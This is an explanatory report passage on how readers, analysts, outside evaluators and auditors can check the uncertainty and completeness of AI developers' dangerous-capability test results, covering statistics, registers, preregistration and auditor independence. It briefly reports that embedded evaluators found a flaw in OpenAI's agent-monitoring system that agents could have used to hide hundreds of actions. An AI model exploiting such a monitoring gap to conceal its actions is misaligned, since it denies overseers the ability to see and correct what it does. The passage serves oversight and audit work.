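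The developer may instead have run the test 20 times and pooled the 2,000 answers as if each came from a new question, a common mistake that also gives plus or minus 2. The reader can't tell which explanation is right, but can ask the developer how many runs there were and what the interval covers.

Readers can sometimes spot a mistake from the score alone. On a single run of 33 questions, 16 correct answers give 48.5% and 17 give 51.5%, so a reported 50% is impossible unless the developer averaged several runs, gave partial credit or dropped a question. Psychologists use the same check, called GRIM, to find errors in published averages.

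Readers can also look for missing tests by comparing a report with the developer's previous one and with the tests the developer committed to in its safety framework. The developer may have a good reason for leaving out a test, for instance that every new model now scores close to 100% on it. But if the previous model came close to the threshold on that test, the developer should explain why it left the test out.

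A reader can do these checks in minutes without anyone's permission. They catch mislabelled intervals, arithmetic errors and tests dropped without mention, but not problems with the score itself, because the reader has to trust both the score and the claim that the questions are independent. For example, a developer that tried ten variants and published the best result could still report a consistent interval around it.

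### From logs and item-level results

An outside analyst who has the result for each question can redo the statistics by grouping related questions, comparing two models question by question, or fitting a different curve, as METR did with its own time horizons. Transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, also show why the model failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires test developers to run their test on a leading model and read the logs by hand, looking for broken tools and connection errors that could lower the score. They must also show that a model or a person can complete at least one sample. Otherwise, failure on a task that nobody could complete would look like evidence that the model is harmless.

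An analyst can check for technical faults by reading a random sample of the failed transcripts. Suppose a model fails 400 of 1,000 tasks, and the analyst reads 50 of the failures, chosen at random, and finds no technical faults. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of failures caused by technical faults is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. Technical faults therefore likely caused at most about 23 of the 400 failures, which could have lowered the score by up to 2.3 percentage points.

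Logs can also reveal discarded runs. Suppose a developer made 100 attempts, threw out 12 as "technical failures" and reported 53 successes in the other 88, or about 60%. The success rate across all 100 would be 53% if the 12 had all failed and 65% if they had all succeeded. This range reflects only the uncertainty about the missing attempts and doesn't include sampling error. Its upper end equals the threshold in the earlier invented example, so the analyst would need to know why the 12 attempts were discarded. Crashes may be more common on long tasks, in which case the remaining 88 are not a fair sample.

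With this level of access, an analyst can catch grading errors, cheating, ungrouped questions and selective discarding, but sees only the logs the developer kept and handed over. A gap in the run numbers may reveal a missing run, but not a whole test stored elsewhere. The analyst also can't tell from old logs how well the model would have done with better prompts.

### From the model

Test questions can leak into training data, and developers can adjust prompts to suit questions they know. Testing the model on questions the developer has never seen avoids both problems.

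NIST launched a programme for this in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), researchers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer models for NIST to test on them. The overview lists three tests, all combining text and images: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), with 641 trials; checking variants in the human genome, with 10,000; and recognising public emergencies, with 3,000. The programme began with results from one example model.

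NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the submitter's name, so a developer that entered 27 variants could not hide all but one of them, as some developers could on Chatbot Arena. Results will also include measures of uncertainty. But none of the three tests measures a dangerous ability, and a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to enter. In its *AITE FAQ*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because there are so few datasets. Even 10,000 trials on genomes cannot show how much scores differ between kinds of task.

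SecureBio applies the same idea to biology. It keeps some tasks to itself, tests models on them regularly, and looks for a gap between those scores and scores on the tasks it shares with collaborators. Small sets of tasks can reveal only large gaps. If a model scored 80% on 100 shared tasks and 66% on 50 private ones, the 95% interval for the 14-point gap would extend about 15 points either way and so include zero. With 500 tasks of each kind, the interval would extend about 5 points either way.

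A repeat done in good faith can also give a different score from the original. If an outsider asks 100 new questions of the same kind, and the developer calculated its 95% interval correctly, the outsider's score will fall inside that interval only about 83% of the time, because both scores have sampling error. The outsider also has to run the same test. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI rewrote a published test of laboratory protocols for o3, replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. Anyone who ran the published version would have measured something different.

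#### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements. The evaluator should at least be able to ask the model open-ended queries, and ideally to examine its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore, enough time, and control over the methods and how the results are presented.

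To meet the standard, SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it had and for how long. These conditions make it possible to repeat a test properly. However, neither Adan and colleagues' summary nor SecureBio's published practices mention confidence intervals, so an evaluator could apparently follow both in full and still publish a percentage without an interval.

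Some institutions can't repeat a test even after helping to design it. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. An institute that doesn't run the models can check whether the questions make sense, but it can't check whether the scores are right.

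Outside evaluators with access to the model can find leaked questions, weak elicitation and results that depend on one harness, but not results the developer chose not to report. If they measure a lower score for a dangerous ability than the developer did, they may simply have had less time to elicit it.

### From inside the company

The remaining problem is selective reporting, which the auditor can catch by comparing the report with a register of every test the developer ran, including the model version, date and result. The auditor also has to check that the register is complete. Every test of a large model uses computing time, so the auditor could pick jobs at random from the developer's computing records and look for each one in the register.

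Suppose the company ran 200 tests and left 10 out of the register. An auditor who traced 30 of the 200 at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the missing tests. If the company had left out only one, the chance would be 15%. Random checks are therefore a good way to detect a habit of hiding results, but they would probably miss a single alarming result. To find that, the auditor would have to look at all the tests of the most dangerous abilities.

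In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside "embedded evaluators" work within their companies. OpenAI had already tried a version of this that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

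The pilot shows that insiders can find faults that no reader of a model report would see. But it examined a monitoring system, not whether scores were reported honestly, and neither company is known to have asked embedded evaluators to compare its reports with a register.

The teams are also small. METR later sent six people to Anthropic with the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that six people can't audit such a company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That is a fair objection to a general audit, but six people could check a register against 30 computing jobs because that is a much smaller task.

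Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A written right for staff to answer an auditor's questions would help.

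Even with full access, an auditor can't learn the result of a test that nobody ran, and can only point out that the developer should have run it.

### Registering tests in advance

A plan registered before testing complements a register kept during it by showing what the developer intended to do as well as what it did. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want outside evaluators to record a plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators would have to justify later changes, and their reports would separate the planned tests from later exploration. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for registering AI evaluations, also has evaluators document and justify departures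 from the plan.

For a dangerous-capability test, the plan should also fix the threshold, the number of questions and the point at which testing stops. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a 95% interval will fall entirely below it about 2.5% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the model is safe. If the developer checks the results after each fifth of the questions and stops as soon as the interval falls below the threshold, this will happen about 7% of the time. The published interval would look normal, and readers could tell that the developer stopped early only by checking the plan.

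A plan can stay secret until testing ends. The developer can deposit it with a government institute or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. When the developer releases the plan, anyone can check that it matches the code.

Registration reveals when a developer has changed a threshold or chosen an analysis after the fact. It doesn't stop a developer from testing a model privately, then registering a plan that it already knows the model will pass. A developer could also register ten plans and report only the one with the most flattering result, unless the list of plans is complete and someone checks it. Registration seems to be very rare so far, since *Evaluation Cards* found no links to registered plans.

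### Scoring past intervals

Developers could also build a record to show that their uncertainty statements are trustworthy. Before testing each new model, a developer would publish a 90% interval for its score on a named test. After several years, anyone could count how many scores fell inside their intervals. About nine in ten should have, and a much lower share would show that the intervals were too narrow.

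Developers should give their forecasts as prediction intervals, because a confidence interval leaves out the sampling error in the later result and would make an honest developer look overconfident.

Counting hits alone would also reward useless forecasts, since an interval from 0% to 100% is never wrong. The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting, penalises both width and misses. For a 90% interval, it is:

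score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the result missed it

Lower scores are better. If a model scores 70%, a forecast of 55% to 65% gets 110 points, which is its width of 10 plus a penalty of 20 for each of the 5 points by which it missed. A forecast of 45% to 75% gets 30. A forecast of 0% to 100% gets 100, so the overconfident forecast does worse than a completely uninformative one.

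The main difficulty is the lack of comparable cases. Suppose a developer's "90%" intervals contain the result only 70% of the time. A scorer who flags developers for four or more misses in ten independent forecasts would catch this 35% of the time. With 20 forecasts and a threshold of five or more misses, the scorer would catch it 76% of the time and would wrongly flag a well-calibrated developer about 4% of the time.

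A developer that released four major models a year and made one forecast for each would need five years to make 20 forecasts. Forecasting five tests per release would shorten this less than fivefold, because a model that does better than expected on one test often does so on the others. If the correlation between errors were 0.5, five forecasts would count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the developer would still need three years to reach the equivalent of 20. By then it would probably have replaced several of the tests, as OpenAI did with its virology test. There may never be enough cases to check estimates of catastrophic risk directly, so a good record of forecasting test scores would be only indirect evidence about a developer's risk estimates.

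### Who has the power to check

Most checking still depends on the developer's consent. The table lists the main arrangements in late 2026. Its entries on the state laws are based on Kalkar and colleagues' comparison.

| Arrangement | What it does | Known rule on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary conditions for outside evaluators | None |
| NIST's withheld-data tests | Voluntary testing, with public results | NIST reports the uncertainty of its own scores |
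| EU AI Act | Since August 2026, the Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines | None fixed, but the Commission can ask |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | None |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators can apply for state recognition, but no developer has to hire one | None |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | None |
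| White House accord | Companies agree to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, without legal force | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary access inside Anthropic and OpenAI | None |

None of these arrangements is known to require anyone to check a developer's own interval. Kalkar and colleagues say an evaluator's final report should explain uncertainty, but they leave "acceptable treatment of uncertainty" to a standards body that would set audit rules.

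The European Commission comes closest to having the necessary powers. Under the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, and can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It could use these powers to ask for item-level results, recompute an interval and repeat the test. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice also calls for external evaluators to have free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

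Of these US state laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an audit. Its auditors will examine assessments of catastrophic risk, which rest partly on test scores, so they could reasonably ask how uncertain those scores are. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments twice a year by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. Connecticut will instead approve up to five organisations to verify AI systems, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This incentive gives companies a reason to take part, but also to look for a lenient verifier.

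### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

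Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank refused the top rating by one agency could go to another. Illinois will require auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but does not specify who decides whether they are.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would assign the evaluators and pay them for finishing agreed stages of work, whatever they concluded. Part of the money would go to repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Another body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with those where mistakes would matter most. Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks were also part of the package of reforms that made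 pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. All four team members belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and so have an interest in demand for evaluators, but the evidence from Gujarat doesn't depend on them.

Who controls the fund matters as much as whether it exists. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The Forum is the developers' industry body, so it would be a poor choice for selecting the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude both companies and evaluators from governing the fund's administrator. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations produce every benchmark score in a model release and that none of them depend on a single funder.

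Besides financial ties, evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, former employers and views about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want regular tests of evaluators' skill, some disguised as ordinary work. This would be easy for statistical checks. An examiner could slip a report with a mislabelled interval into an auditor's workload and see whether the auditor noticed.

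### What auditors may publish

An auditor that finds a misleading interval can help readers only if it is free to publish the finding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

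Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts.

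OpenAI's summer pilot had stricter terms. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluators never obtained a missing result or OpenAI removed it. SecureBio's rule is better because readers learn whether anything SecureBio withheld materially affects its conclusions.

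Attestations can partly make up for withholding hazardous details, but only if they are specific. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that somebody skimmed a summary. A useful version would read: "We saw all 33 questions and the graded answers, recalculated the 95% interval, and compared the reported runs with the company's register. We did not test the model ourselves." This shows readers which checks were done without helping an attacker.

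Auditors should also be free to report that they couldn't reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues would accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding records. In their scheme, a neutral authority would settle disputes over access.

### Security and cost

The developers' main objection is that outsiders could take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts confidentiality agreements and limits on copying documents, but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too close to the company. Rotation would be hard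 to combine with a ban on working at two companies at once, because few people are qualified.

Some checks put a company's secrets at much greater risk than others. An evaluator who reads training code could learn something valuable to a rival. A file that lists question numbers, group numbers and a 1 or 0 for each answer reveals almost nothing about how the company built the model, but it is enough to recompute a clustered interval or compare two models. Security is therefore a good reason to control evaluators' access inside the company, but a weak reason to withhold anonymised results.

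The checks also vary in how much time and money they take. Recomputing an interval takes seconds, and reading 50 transcripts takes perhaps a few days. Repeating a large agent test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a permanent team inside the company costs far more. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm claims about critical abilities and safeguards. It would be sensible to recompute intervals and read transcripts for every published score, and to keep repeat tests and inspections of the register for scores on which a release depends. Kalkar and colleagues would also scale fees to the size of the company, so that a small developer would pay less than OpenAI.
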